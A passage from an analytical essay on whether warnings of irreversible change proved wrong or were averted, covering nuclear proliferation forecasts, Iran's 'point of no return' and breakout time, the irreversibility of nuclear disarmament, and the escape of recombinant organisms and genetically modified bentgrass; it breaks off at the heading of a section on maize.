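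McNamara had also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. He put China's motivation at "high", Israel's and Egypt's at "moderate to high", West Germany's at "moderate" and the rest at low or unclear. A forecast based only on ratings above "moderate" would have named China, Israel and Egypt, and been right about China and Israel. Kennedy left these ratings out of his public figures, which counted countries that merely had good engineers along with those trying to build a bomb. This made the danger sound much larger.

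Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, so his defenders can say the danger was averted. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) credits treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties for countries caught trying to build a bomb with limiting the spread. In 1960, American analysts had already predicted that European countries would hold back as long as they could trust American protection.

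Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives the treaty less credit. He counts seventeen serious national projects to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and those took about seventeen years. The slowdown had begun by the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections were so weak that inspectors, like Western intelligence services, missed a huge Iraqi programme until 1991. Hymans blames most of the failures on rulers who interfered with their own scientists. His argument explains why attempts to build a bomb failed, but most of the fifteen or twenty-five countries in Kennedy's warning never seriously tried.

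For those countries, a 1962 table by the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, which Yusuf reproduces, is more useful evidence. It describes the attitudes of ten countries before the treaty existed. Canada, India and Japan were hostile to having their own nuclear force. So were Sweden and Switzerland, though people there disputed the question. Germany and Italy wanted to share weapons with allies. If those attitudes would have lasted without any treaty, Kennedy's figure was too high. If they lasted because the United States kept its promises and the treaty assured each country that its neighbours would abstain too, his warning helped to avert the outcome. India later changed its mind, which shows that such attitudes could shift. For the group as a whole, it remains undecided whether the warning was wrong or helped to prevent what it predicted.

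### Six decades of forecasts

Yusuf surveyed the wider record of forecasts, from the 1940s to 2007. He used declassified American intelligence estimates and English-language studies by independent experts from several countries, but no forecasts by Soviet or Chinese analysts. Most forecasters overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons and how soon. Independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies.

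Yusuf traces much of the early error to the assumption that any country able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. In the same year the National Planning Association, an American research body, used measures of industry and technology to list twelve countries that could make a few plutonium bombs within five years. Only three of them, France, China and India, have built any. The list was a poor guide to which countries would build bombs, although it may have been quite accurate about their capabilities.

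The clearest exception to this pattern of overestimates is the Soviet test of 1949, which came four years before the date analysts thought most likely. The record on China is mixed. In 1957 analysts placed it among the least likely candidates, but in 1960 they correctly predicted a test between 1962 and 1964. In 1962 they moved the date back by as much as several years. Yusuf also says that American intelligence completely missed China's progress, but these forecasts, which he himself describes, are less damning than that. Underestimates matter because a government that has learned from false alarms to ignore every forecast will be unprepared when a country tests a weapon earlier than expected.

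A single test by a new nuclear power could also make a forecaster overreact. Beaton was among the optimists in 1962, but after China's test he wrote that eight more countries could join the nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985, and that there could be 32 by 1995. Of the eight, only Pakistan and South Africa built weapons. Later shocks had a similar effect on forecasts, but Hymans notes that fewer states than ever were doing suspicious nuclear work after the Indian test of 1974, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and three North Korean tests.

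The results of surveys of this kind depend on which forecasts an author chooses to include. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues avoided that problem in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* by collecting probabilities in advance. In 1988 and again in 1997, they asked people how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. When they scored the answers in 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had met that definition.

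The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A 90% forecast for an event that does not happen scores 0.81, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034, and the other forecasters, well-educated people from other fields, averaged 0.057. Always predicting that nothing would change would have scored about 0.08.

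The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for the others (37 of 83). Both groups overestimated the risk on average, as Yusuf's experts had, but the specialists overestimated it by less. Specialists on borders and secession, by contrast, did no better than anyone else at predicting border changes.

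The study included only four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which they thought forecasters had a fair chance of being right, and those forecasters already knew how inaccurate the predictions of the 1960s had been. Even so, the result is a reason to give a proliferation specialist's warning more weight than a general commentator's, as long as the specialist attaches a probability and a date.

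Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Recent analysts have been more careful than Kennedy about predicting how many will follow. In 2020 Brewer and colleagues described seven trends that could make further spread more likely, including declining trust in American protection and weaker sanctions, but deliberately gave no number. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article on Iran's nuclear strategy, raises the possibility that renewed interest in nuclear energy will bring more countries close to being able to build a bomb. These warnings can help a government decide what to watch, but nobody will be able to check in 2040 whether they were right.

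### Iran and the moving point of no return

Officials have used the phrase "point of no return" more literally about Iran's nuclear programme than about almost any other technology. In October 2004 the Los Angeles Times' *Israel May Have Iran in Its Sights* reported that Israel was willing to launch a military strike if it concluded that Iran was approaching that point. The Washington Institute's *In Their Own Words* (2009) collected statements from the following five years. By 2009, according to The Forward's *With Each New Assessment, Iran's Nuclear Clock Is Reset*, Israeli intelligence had announced a point of no return almost every year. The Israeli military used the phrase again on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked Iran, according to AFP's *Israel army says had intel Iran nuclear programme nearing 'point of no return'* (2025).

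Some speakers used other words for the same idea, such as a "red line" or a "technological threshold":

| Date | Speaker | What would mark the point | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Gerald Steinberg, Israeli analyst | Ability to make bomb-grade uranium by the kilogram | Six months to three years | Los Angeles Times |
| January 2005 | Shaul Mofaz, defence minister | Enrichment of uranium | "Very close" | Washington Institute |
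| May 2006 | Ehud Olmert, prime minister | Being able to have a bomb within six or eight months at any time | Months, not years | Washington Institute |
| September 2006 | Tzipi Livni, foreign minister | Mastering the knowledge of enrichment | "A few months" | Washington Institute |
| August 2008 | Ephraim Halevy, former intelligence chief | Last year in which an extraordinary effort might stop Iran | 2009 | Washington Institute |
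| March 2009 | Amos Yadlin, head of military intelligence | "Technological threshold" | Already crossed | The Forward |
| June 2025 | Israeli military | Thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium, with fortified underground plants | "Approaching" | AFP |

Israeli and American officials disagreed about when Iran would pass the point of no return partly because they defined it differently, as Herzog (2005) explained in *The Ticking Clock toward a Nuclear Iran*. Israeli officials defined it as the point when Iran would master the fuel cycle and be able to enrich uranium to weapons grade on its own. They expected this to take six to twelve months, and thought Iran would then need about three more years to produce enough material for a bomb. American officials defined it as the point when Iran would have enough fissile material, which sustains a nuclear explosion, for its first device. They thought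 that was at least five years away.

The Israelis argued that a country that knew how to enrich uranium could do it again in a hidden plant, which would be much harder to stop. The Americans believed it might still be possible to halt the programme while Iran was building up its stock. They could both be right, because a programme can become harder to stop without becoming impossible to stop. Someone who heard only the phrase "point of no return" would have thought that one side had its facts wrong.

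Whether Iran passed the point of no return depends on the definition. Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to a level suitable for reactor fuel, about when the Israelis had expected it to overcome its technical problems. Their forecast was correct if mastering low-level enrichment is enough to meet the definition. They also expected Iran to have enough material for a bomb about three years later, which did not happen. By 2009 Iran had low-enriched uranium that it could have turned into bomb material with further work, but it had not done so. Under the American definition, Iran had still not reached the point of no return in 2010. By 2023 it had uranium enriched to 60%, which according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* it could have used directly in a crude device, so it had arguably met the American definition too.

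A country that reaches a nuclear threshold may still be able to turn back. In December 2006, two months after North Korea's first test, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said that she did not think a country "ever passes the point of no return", because its government could always decide to change course. South Africa had already done so. But if a possible change of mind always counts as a way back, no claim that a country has passed the point of no return could ever be true, and Rice's position is as hard to test as the one she rejected. Uzi Arad, the Israeli prime minister's national security adviser, made a more useful objection in 2009. He called the term misleading because Iran still faced specific obstacles, such as the low enrichment of its uranium, and there was still time to stop it.

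### Breakout time

Breakout time is a measurable replacement for the point of no return. It is the time a country would need to make enough fissile material for one weapon. For uranium, it depends mainly on how much uranium the country has, how enriched that uranium already is, and how fast the country's centrifuges work. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and a weapon normally uses uranium enriched to about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, which separates the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest.

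Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The work needed to turn feed into product, leaving some waste, is:

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, T and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are their shares of uranium-235. Breakout time is roughly W divided by the work that the centrifuges can do each month. Suppose a country wants 25 kilograms of uranium at 90% and its centrifuges can do 400 units of work a month. The waste is assumed to contain 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% uranium-235 in the three cases:

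| Starting material | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | About 4,800 units | 12 months |
| Reactor fuel, 3.67% | About 1,300 units | Just over 3 months |
| Highly enriched, 60% | About 56 units | 4 days |

Rearranging the centrifuges would add some time in practice, but almost three quarters of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches the 3.67% used in reactor fuel. This is why the Israelis worried about low enrichment, and why a limit on the stock of enriched uranium matters as much as a limit on centrifuges.

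The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%, and to about 5,000 centrifuges for enriching it. American officials said that this lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Iran had mastered enrichment years earlier and kept that knowledge, but diplomacy still moved the country further from a bomb. If the 2006 claim about a point of no return meant that nobody could move Iran further from a bomb, the agreement showed that it was wrong.

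The gain did not last. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60%. By October 2023, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Iran could recover so quickly partly because of the knowledge that had worried the Israelis in 2005.

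Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a broader campaign against the country began in 2026. The strikes damaged the plants but made breakout time harder to estimate, because Iran restricted inspectors' access to the bombed sites. Estimates since then have relied partly on guesses about how much enriched uranium Iran can still reach and how many centrifuges it can still run. If nobody can confirm a longer breakout time, it may be more dangerous than a short one that inspectors can measure.

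Even a well-measured breakout time covers only the time needed to produce the nuclear material. A country also has to build a working device and a means of delivering it. American intelligence agencies judged until mid-2024 that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, although it could have produced the uranium in weeks. Breakout time is therefore a poor forecast of when a country will have a bomb. It measures how long other governments would have to respond if that country decided to make the material for one.

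### Wrong, or averted?

The strikes of June 2025 showed that Iran's enemies could still destroy its plants. This proves that Iran had not passed the point of no return only if the phrase meant the moment after which no attack could damage the programme. The strikes do not settle whether Iran had passed the moment after which no attack could permanently remove its ability to build a bomb. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli strategist, said in the Los Angeles Times in 2004 that Israel would have to hit at least three or four sites, and that a smaller attack would delay the programme by no more than a year or two.

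The answer also depends on who would have to do the reversing. Kam thought that stopping Iran was a task for a superpower, and in its 2025 statement the Israeli military stressed Iran's fortified underground plants. American bombers might have been able to destroy some of those plants even if Israel could not. Israel might then have passed a point of no return that the United States had not, just as a city may be unable to afford to withdraw a technology when a national government still could.

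Several facts support a verdict of "averted". Iran halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*. According to a Christian Science Monitor timeline, American officials credited sanctions with slowing Iran in 2010, and the Stuxnet computer virus disrupted its centrifuges through 2011. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the departing head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that Iran could not produce a weapon until 2015. In 2022 Tetlock's team asked colleagues which of twelve countries might plausibly have had a different nuclear history over the previous 25 years. Iran was the only one that respondents judged at least moderately likely to have had one.

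The earliest warnings about Iran are the easiest to call wrong. The Forward reports that in 1995 a senior Israeli official said Iran would have the bomb in "more or less five years" unless a foreign power interrupted the programme. Iran had no bomb in 2000, and the sabotage in 2010 came too late to explain that. Hymans sees Iran's slow progress since the mid-1980s as part of a general slowdown caused by governments mismanaging their own nuclear projects. Later forecasts are harder to judge because technical trouble, sanctions, sabotage and Iran's own hesitation were by then all delaying the programme.

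Military action can also encourage the programme it is meant to stop. In 1981 Israel destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Hymans argues that the reactor was not a genuine proliferation threat and that the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to order a secret weapons project. If he is right, the raid helped cause the danger that some people credit it with averting. Iran might respond to the strikes by giving up, or it might conclude that stopping short of a bomb is unsafe.

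The claims of 2005 and 2006 were therefore right that Iran would learn to enrich uranium, and roughly right about when, but they were wrong if they meant that nobody could then lengthen its path to a bomb. The warning of June 2025 is undecided because the Israeli military said that Iran would be able to obtain a weapon "within a short period of time", without saying how short, and then attacked, so nobody could observe what Iran would have done if left alone. The military could have made the warning checkable by naming a date after which no strike by Israel and the United States could keep Iran's breakout time above a year for the next five years. Testing that claim would still require inspectors to find and weigh the uranium.

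## Can nuclear disarmament be made irreversible, and how is that measured?

A country that gives up its nuclear weapons by choice may be able to build them again, just as a country whose nuclear plants have been bombed may. Many people conclude that disarmament can never be permanent, since nobody can uninvent the bomb. "The atomic fire cannot be extinguished", wrote a group of American defence scholars quoted in MacKenzie's essay collection *Knowing Machines* (1996). If they are right, the world passed a point of no return in 1945, and no government could ever make it impossible again to build nuclear weapons.

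### Skills that die with people

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that this common belief is largely wrong. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper summary of their research, they explained that building a bomb takes two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as equations and diagrams, and it will survive as long as libraries do. Tacit knowledge is what people can do but cannot fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle, which children don't learn from a list of instructions.

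People pass on tacit knowledge by working side by side, and they lose it if they stop practising. If nobody designs a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the last designers will die without successors. A country that wants the bomb again will have the textbooks but will have to rediscover the skills, which could in principle be as hard as acquiring them the first time.

The argument works only if bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. The fuller version in *Knowing Machines* offers three kinds of evidence that it does. The first comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicists expected an easy job. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be simple to build once there was enough plutonium. The first staffing plan, from autumn 1942, listed 43 people. Less than three years later, the technical staff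 was about 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at every point of a sphere at almost the same instant. MacKenzie concedes that some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge that engineers in other fields already had.

The second kind of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's yield came within 25% of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One man tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Many of these people had a motive to stress judgement and experience, since they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. But neither the minority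 who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have gained by saying that their programs were enough, denied that judgement mattered.

The third kind is the record of countries that built a bomb after the United States:

| Country | Help with the design | Start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942–1945, 3 years |
| Soviet Union | A diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 1945–1949, 4 years |
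| Britain | A manual that scientists back from Los Alamos helped to write from memory | 1947–1952, 5 years |
| France | No known design to copy | 1955–1960, 5 years |
| China | Shredded but legible notes that Soviet advisers left behind | About 1955–1964, 9 years |

The Soviet and British teams set out to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. In 1944, British planners imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 more than 1,000 were working on the weapon alone. The British explosive charges shrank unevenly as they set, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

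These durations are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and some had less money or less urgency. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952, is a better test of design skill because it had access to the national stock of material and to the Los Alamos files. Its first two bombs failed, and the first didn't destroy the tower it was mounted on. However, Livermore was deliberately trying a new kind of core. The foreign programmes also all seem to have succeeded at their first test, which counts against any strong version of the argument.

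MacKenzie also gives three reasons why a second invention would be easier than the first. Everyone would know that a bomb is possible. Engineers could bring relevant skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. And a country content with a crude weapon might need far less judgement than the laboratories did. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that someone with the nuclear material could build the rest around two kitchen mixing bowls, though he later signed a more cautious assessment.

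The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than "uninvention" suggests. A long break in weapons work would slow rearmament, perhaps enough for other countries to notice it in time. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction. He declines to estimate how many months or years the friction would add, because the time spent on design can't be distinguished in the historical record from the time spent making material.

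### A principle without a definition

Diplomats wanted nuclear disarmament to last. In 2000, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, the fifth of which was that "the principle of irreversibility" should apply to nuclear disarmament and to related reductions in arms. According to a working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2021), the treaty does not mention irreversibility. The thirteen steps did not define it.

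American and Russian officials had used the word more narrowly in 1994, to mean that neither side would build new weapons from nuclear material it had declared surplus. Inspectors can check that by weighing the material and sealing the containers. But the definition does not cover new material, so a country could satisfy it while enriching uranium for new weapons. The treaty's members extended the word to the disarmament of whole countries without saying what would count as success. In 2025 the organisers of a conference at Wilton Park, a British venue for diplomatic meetings, still called the principle "underdeveloped" (Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025*).

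In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) tried to give the word "irreversible" a practical meaning. The Swiss government funded the report, which they wrote for VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to check compliance with treaties. Borrowing from Sunstein's work on environmental harm, they treated irreversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how costly and difficult rearming would be. They did not use the dictionary definition, an act that nobody can undo, because no disarmament could meet it, since a country with enough will and resources can always rearm.

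Disarmament is easiest to reverse when a country takes its warheads apart but keeps the pieces, and hardest when it gives up its nuclear industry altogether. The table lists some of the steps in between, and each row assumes the country has also taken the steps above it. A pit is the uranium or plutonium core of a warhead.

| What the country has given up | What it would have to do to rearm |
|---|---|
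| Assembled warheads | Put the stored parts back together |
| Pits | Make new pits from stored material |
| Factories for pits and warheads | Rebuild or convert factories first |
| All weapons-usable uranium and plutonium | Produce or obtain new material as well |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Build those plants before producing any |
| Power reactors and the rest of its nuclear industry | Start again with little except what people remember |

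On this scale, even a modest measure has a definite value. North Korea once agreed to disable parts of its nuclear site at Yongbyon, which was meant to prevent it from restarting them for about a year. Cliff and colleagues call this "hardly an irreversible setback". But anyone could have checked the claim that North Korea could not restart the plant within a year by timing any restart.

In 2018 a working group of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which develops methods for inspecting disarmament, proposed four measures: the cost of rearming, its difficulty, the time it would take and the chance that someone would notice. The last two belong together, because other governments can respond only after they find out:

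warning time = rearmament time − time to detection

Rearmament time, unlike breakout time, includes building the warhead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would need 36 months to rebuild ten warheads and that inspectors would detect the work after 6 months. Its neighbours would have 30 months to react. If the country had kept its pits and could rebuild in 4 months, the inspectors would detect the work 2 months after the warheads were finished. Destroying the pits or improving the inspections would give the neighbours more warning, but only destroying the pits would make rearming harder. Cliff and colleagues therefore warn against treating verification as irreversibility.

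The table leaves out knowledge because a government can't scrap it on a given date. A background paper for Wilton Park (2023) assumed that the necessary expertise would last for many generations, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the tacit part might vanish within two. How long it lasts probably depends on what else the country keeps. Engineers who run reactors and machine uranium will retain some of the skills that bomb-makers need, so the last row of the table may matter more for the skills it preserves than for the reactors themselves.

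### Enough irreversibility, and for which country

The same working group distinguished "adequate irreversibility", which means making rearmament harder by some worthwhile amount, from "total irreversibility", a permanent guarantee. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that nobody can achieve total irreversibility. He treats it as a regulative ideal, the philosopher Immanuel Kant's term for a standard that people can approach but never reach, like perfect justice.

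Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, also separates a country's capacity to rearm from its intent. Capacity consists of materials, expertise and factories, while intent depends on what a government and its people believe nuclear weapons are for. Inspectors can examine much of the capacity, which usually takes years to rebuild. Intent is harder to observe and can change after one election or invasion. A long rearmament time is valuable partly because it gives a government that has decided to rearm time to reconsider.

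The two also affect each other. Ritchie points out that a weapons programme needs constant upkeep, because somebody has to fund it, train recruits, write manuals and replace old equipment. If politicians lose interest, capacity shrinks even without a treaty. He acknowledges that his account of how this might happen is speculative, because no long-established nuclear power has disarmed, though South Africa comes closest.

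### South Africa

South Africa began its weapons programme in 1971 and had a bomb by 1979, according to the chronology in *Knowing Machines*. It later dismantled its small arsenal in secret, admitted in 1993 that the arsenal had existed, and let inspectors verify the dismantling afterwards. This took it at least to the first step on VERTIC's scale. Much of the relevant expertise remained. Foreign help with nuclear power had made South African engineers more competent, and the country still runs a nuclear power station.

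South Africa's first bomb took about eight years, including the time needed to learn to enrich uranium. Eight years is a reasonable starting estimate for a second attempt if the enriched uranium, the enrichment plant and the experienced staff were all gone. If the uranium remained, the estimate should be much shorter, because producing nuclear material has usually been far more expensive and conspicuous than designing the weapon. An estimate of rearmament time is therefore meaningful only if it states the year, the stock of material and the number of weapons to be built.

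The South African case fits poorly with the argument from tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that South Africa took some of the short cuts open to a country that wants only a crude device. A crude design depends less on its designers' fine judgement, so the country loses less when they retire. They also report that American intelligence could follow even this small, secret programme in reasonable detail. A second attempt might therefore be fairly quick but still give other countries some warning.

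Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, attributes South Africa's disarmament in large part to politics, and capacity does not explain it. White minority rule was ending, as was the communist threat that had preoccupied the country's military planners. Argentina and Brazil also abandoned their early nuclear programmes as they moved from military rule to democracy. Ukraine relied on assurances about its territory when it gave up Soviet weapons that it could not have maintained or used effectively, and Ford thinks mixed feelings about that decision would be understandable now. Russia's invasion gave Ukrainians a reason to want nuclear material without adding to their stock of it.

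### Is a matter of degree irreversibility at all?

Ford, a former American arms control official, objects to the whole vocabulary of irreversibility. He argues that anyone who can build a bomb from scratch once can do it again, and more easily, because everybody now knows that it works. How long rearmament would take and what it would cost are interesting questions, but they are matters of degree, and the word "irreversible" does not allow for degrees. He adds that it makes no moral sense to demand the impossible.

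He is right about the dictionary definition, and the specialists he criticises mostly agree that total irreversibility is out of reach. In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) write that on purely technical grounds truly irreversible disarmament does not exist. They want rearmament to be so expensive, so slow and so likely to be discovered and punished internationally that no government would seriously consider it.

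A government deciding whether to scrap its own weapons needs to know how much warning it would have if a rival began to rebuild, so measuring how hard disarmament is to reverse is more useful than asking whether it is absolutely irreversible. Fire doors are rated in a similar way, by how many minutes they can hold back a fire. Ford himself treats irreversibility as a matter of degree when he discusses the United States. He complains that it ran down its weapons factories so far after the Cold War that it cannot now make many additional warheads, and that restoring them is slow and expensive. He calls this "a high degree of irreversibility".

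Ford's more serious objection is that making disarmament hard to reverse may be a bad idea. After the Cold War the United States kept some retired warheads in storage as insurance, and he argues that without them it would have cut its deployed forces more slowly. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that disarmed countries keep the ability to rebuild their weapons, so that each would know the others could quickly match any cheating. The American National Academy of Sciences later warned that under such a plan, permitted weapons work would help conceal forbidden work, and countries might race to rearm in a crisis. Ford also doubts that Schell's plan would work.

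Schell wanted rearmament to be quick and to take roughly the same time for all the former nuclear powers, while supporters of irreversibility want it to be slow. Both preferences make sense only if irreversibility is a matter of degree.

According to Mayhew and colleagues, the measures that would give the most confidence, such as destroying every enrichment and reprocessing plant, would also cost the most and require the most intrusive inspections. They would also conflict with the right to civilian nuclear energy that the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees. Governments will have to negotiate how much irreversibility is sufficient, and they have not agreed on how to define it or on a figure for how much is enough.

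A treaty could set a measurable standard for irreversibility. As a hypothetical example, it might require that a disarmed country with its own nuclear power industry be unable to build ten warheads in less than four years or for less than $20 billion. A hidden store of warhead cores would show that the country did not meet this standard. So would a credible plan to build the ten warheads in two years, produced by experienced engineers who had inspected its remaining plants. The irreversibility principle adopted in 2000 cannot be tested this way because it named no country, period or cost.

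## Were biologists right that released organisms and genes could not be recalled?

For half a century, biologists have warned that releasing an altered organism could be irreversible, because a living thing that escapes can multiply without anyone's help. These warnings usually combine two claims: that nobody could remove the organism or its genes, and that they would do harm. Several altered plants have since escaped, and in those cases one claim held but the other did not.

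### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They copied this recombinant DNA by putting it into bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter to *Science*, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. It warned that new genetic elements "might possibly become widely disseminated" among people, animals and plants.

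Berg and colleagues predicted very little. They said their concern was based on potential risk, since there were few data, and they gave no probability or date. They also did not say the spread would be irreversible. They wanted the pause to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments on the dangers.

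Laboratories everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide whether to end it. Their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), let most of the work resume behind physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. The participants matched the barriers to their estimates of risk and deferred the most dangerous experiments. They left open how large the risks were, because hardly anyone had measured them.

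Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose work had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, thought this missed the point. According to the Luxembourg magazine forum (2015), he warned in *Science* in 1976 that the experiments were frighteningly irrevocable. He wrote that people can stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes him asking whether scientists had the right to counteract "irreversibly" the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years. Another biochemist, Liebe Cavalieri, said in a text reprinted on the web page *Dr. Liebe Frank Cavalieri (born 1919)* that a new form of life, once released, could not be controlled, and went further than Chargaff by saying that its effects could not be reversed either.

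### How the rules were relaxed

The NIH's 1976 safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research applied only to researchers it funded, and they ruled out deliberate releases for the time being. A long argument over loosening them ended with a revision in December 1978, which Fredrickson, who had fought for it as NIH director, recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes a further change in January 1980, which lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies.

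The evidence for relaxing the rules was mostly about K-12. It had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had largely lost the ability to settle in a human gut. When volunteers swallowed it, it disappeared within days. In a test closer to a worst case, NIH researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. One signatory of the 1974 letter later doubted that the group would have raised the issue as it did if its members had known how secure the strain would prove to be.

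According to Time, Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard, was confident enough to offer publicly to drink the material. Doing so would have tested whether one dose made one healthy man ill, but not whether the new genes could pass from his gut bacteria to other species, the subject of the 1974 letter.

Laboratories and factories have since grown recombinant organisms on an enormous scale, including the bacteria that make insulin, without causing the epidemic that the most pessimistic critics expected. This counts against Cavalieri, who imagined a disease "attacking millions in its path", but much less against Berg and colleagues, who asked for an evaluation of the risks, which was then carried out.

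Others say that the precautions averted the danger. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment required for much of the work, and no outbreak followed, so the stricter rules were probably unnecessary for those experiments. But researchers kept using the weakened strain, which the guidelines had encouraged them to choose. Nobody spent those decades doing the same work in hardy gut bacteria without precautions, so we don't know whether the choice of strain prevented any harm. We also don't know whether scientists' continued restrictions on experiments with toxins and antibiotic resistance have prevented any.

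A third view is that the warnings could not be checked, which is true of much of Chargaff's letter. He objected to the choice of *E. coli* because it lives in people, but he did not say when the effects would appear, so a decade without them would not have counted against him. His sentence about recall is conditional, however, so the release of some other organism can test it. The best tests so far have come from farming.

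### A grass that would not come back

Whether people can remove an escaped organism depends on how fast it multiplies and how much of it they can find. Let n be the number of plants this year, m the number that each surviving plant leaves next year, and k the share that people destroy before it breeds. Then:

next year's number = m(1 − k)·n

If each surviving plant leaves m plants the next year and people destroy a fraction k of them, the population shrinks only if m(1 − k) is below 1, so k has to be above 1 − 1/m. If m is three, people have to destroy more than two thirds of the plants every year. If m is below 1, the plant dies out by itself.

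Creeping bentgrass, which covers many golf courses, spreads by tiny seeds, by pollen and by shoots that take root where they touch the ground. Two American companies, Scotts and Monsanto, developed a version that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup. High Country News reports that farmers planted 420 acres of it in Jefferson County, Oregon, and 80 acres in Canyon County, Idaho. The Oregon site was an irrigated patch surrounded by dry sagebrush, chosen to keep the plant away from the state's grass-seed farms. In August 2003 two windstorms carried seed out of the fields, and pollen fertilised ordinary bentgrass as far as 13 miles away. The magazine concluded that "there was no calling it back".

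The Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000, the legal maximum, and the company set out to find and kill the plants. In 2010, farmers in Malheur County, where nobody had ever grown the grass, noticed that Roundup had no effect on it, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting. A news report reposted by the campaign group GMWatch said that by the following year Scotts had found the grass along canals in an area 5 miles wide and 15 miles long. Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows* reports that the company counted 424 plants in Malheur County and 441 in Jefferson County one later spring.

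The 865 plants are only the ones the crews found. Water, wind and birds carry the seeds, and the grass crosses with other species to produce hybrids that a searcher may not recognise. The obvious herbicide doesn't work on it. A large company has worked for more than ten years without reversing the spread, so Chargaff's sentence holds in this case.

The harm has been modest. OPB describes the grass as mainly an annoyance, and Scotts found none in tilled fields, where ploughing disturbs it. The eventual harm is unknown, since some scientists expect the grass to keep spreading and the federal wildlife agency had opposed its approval. Still, Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose* reports that the Department of Agriculture later agreed not to regulate it.

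### A maize that did

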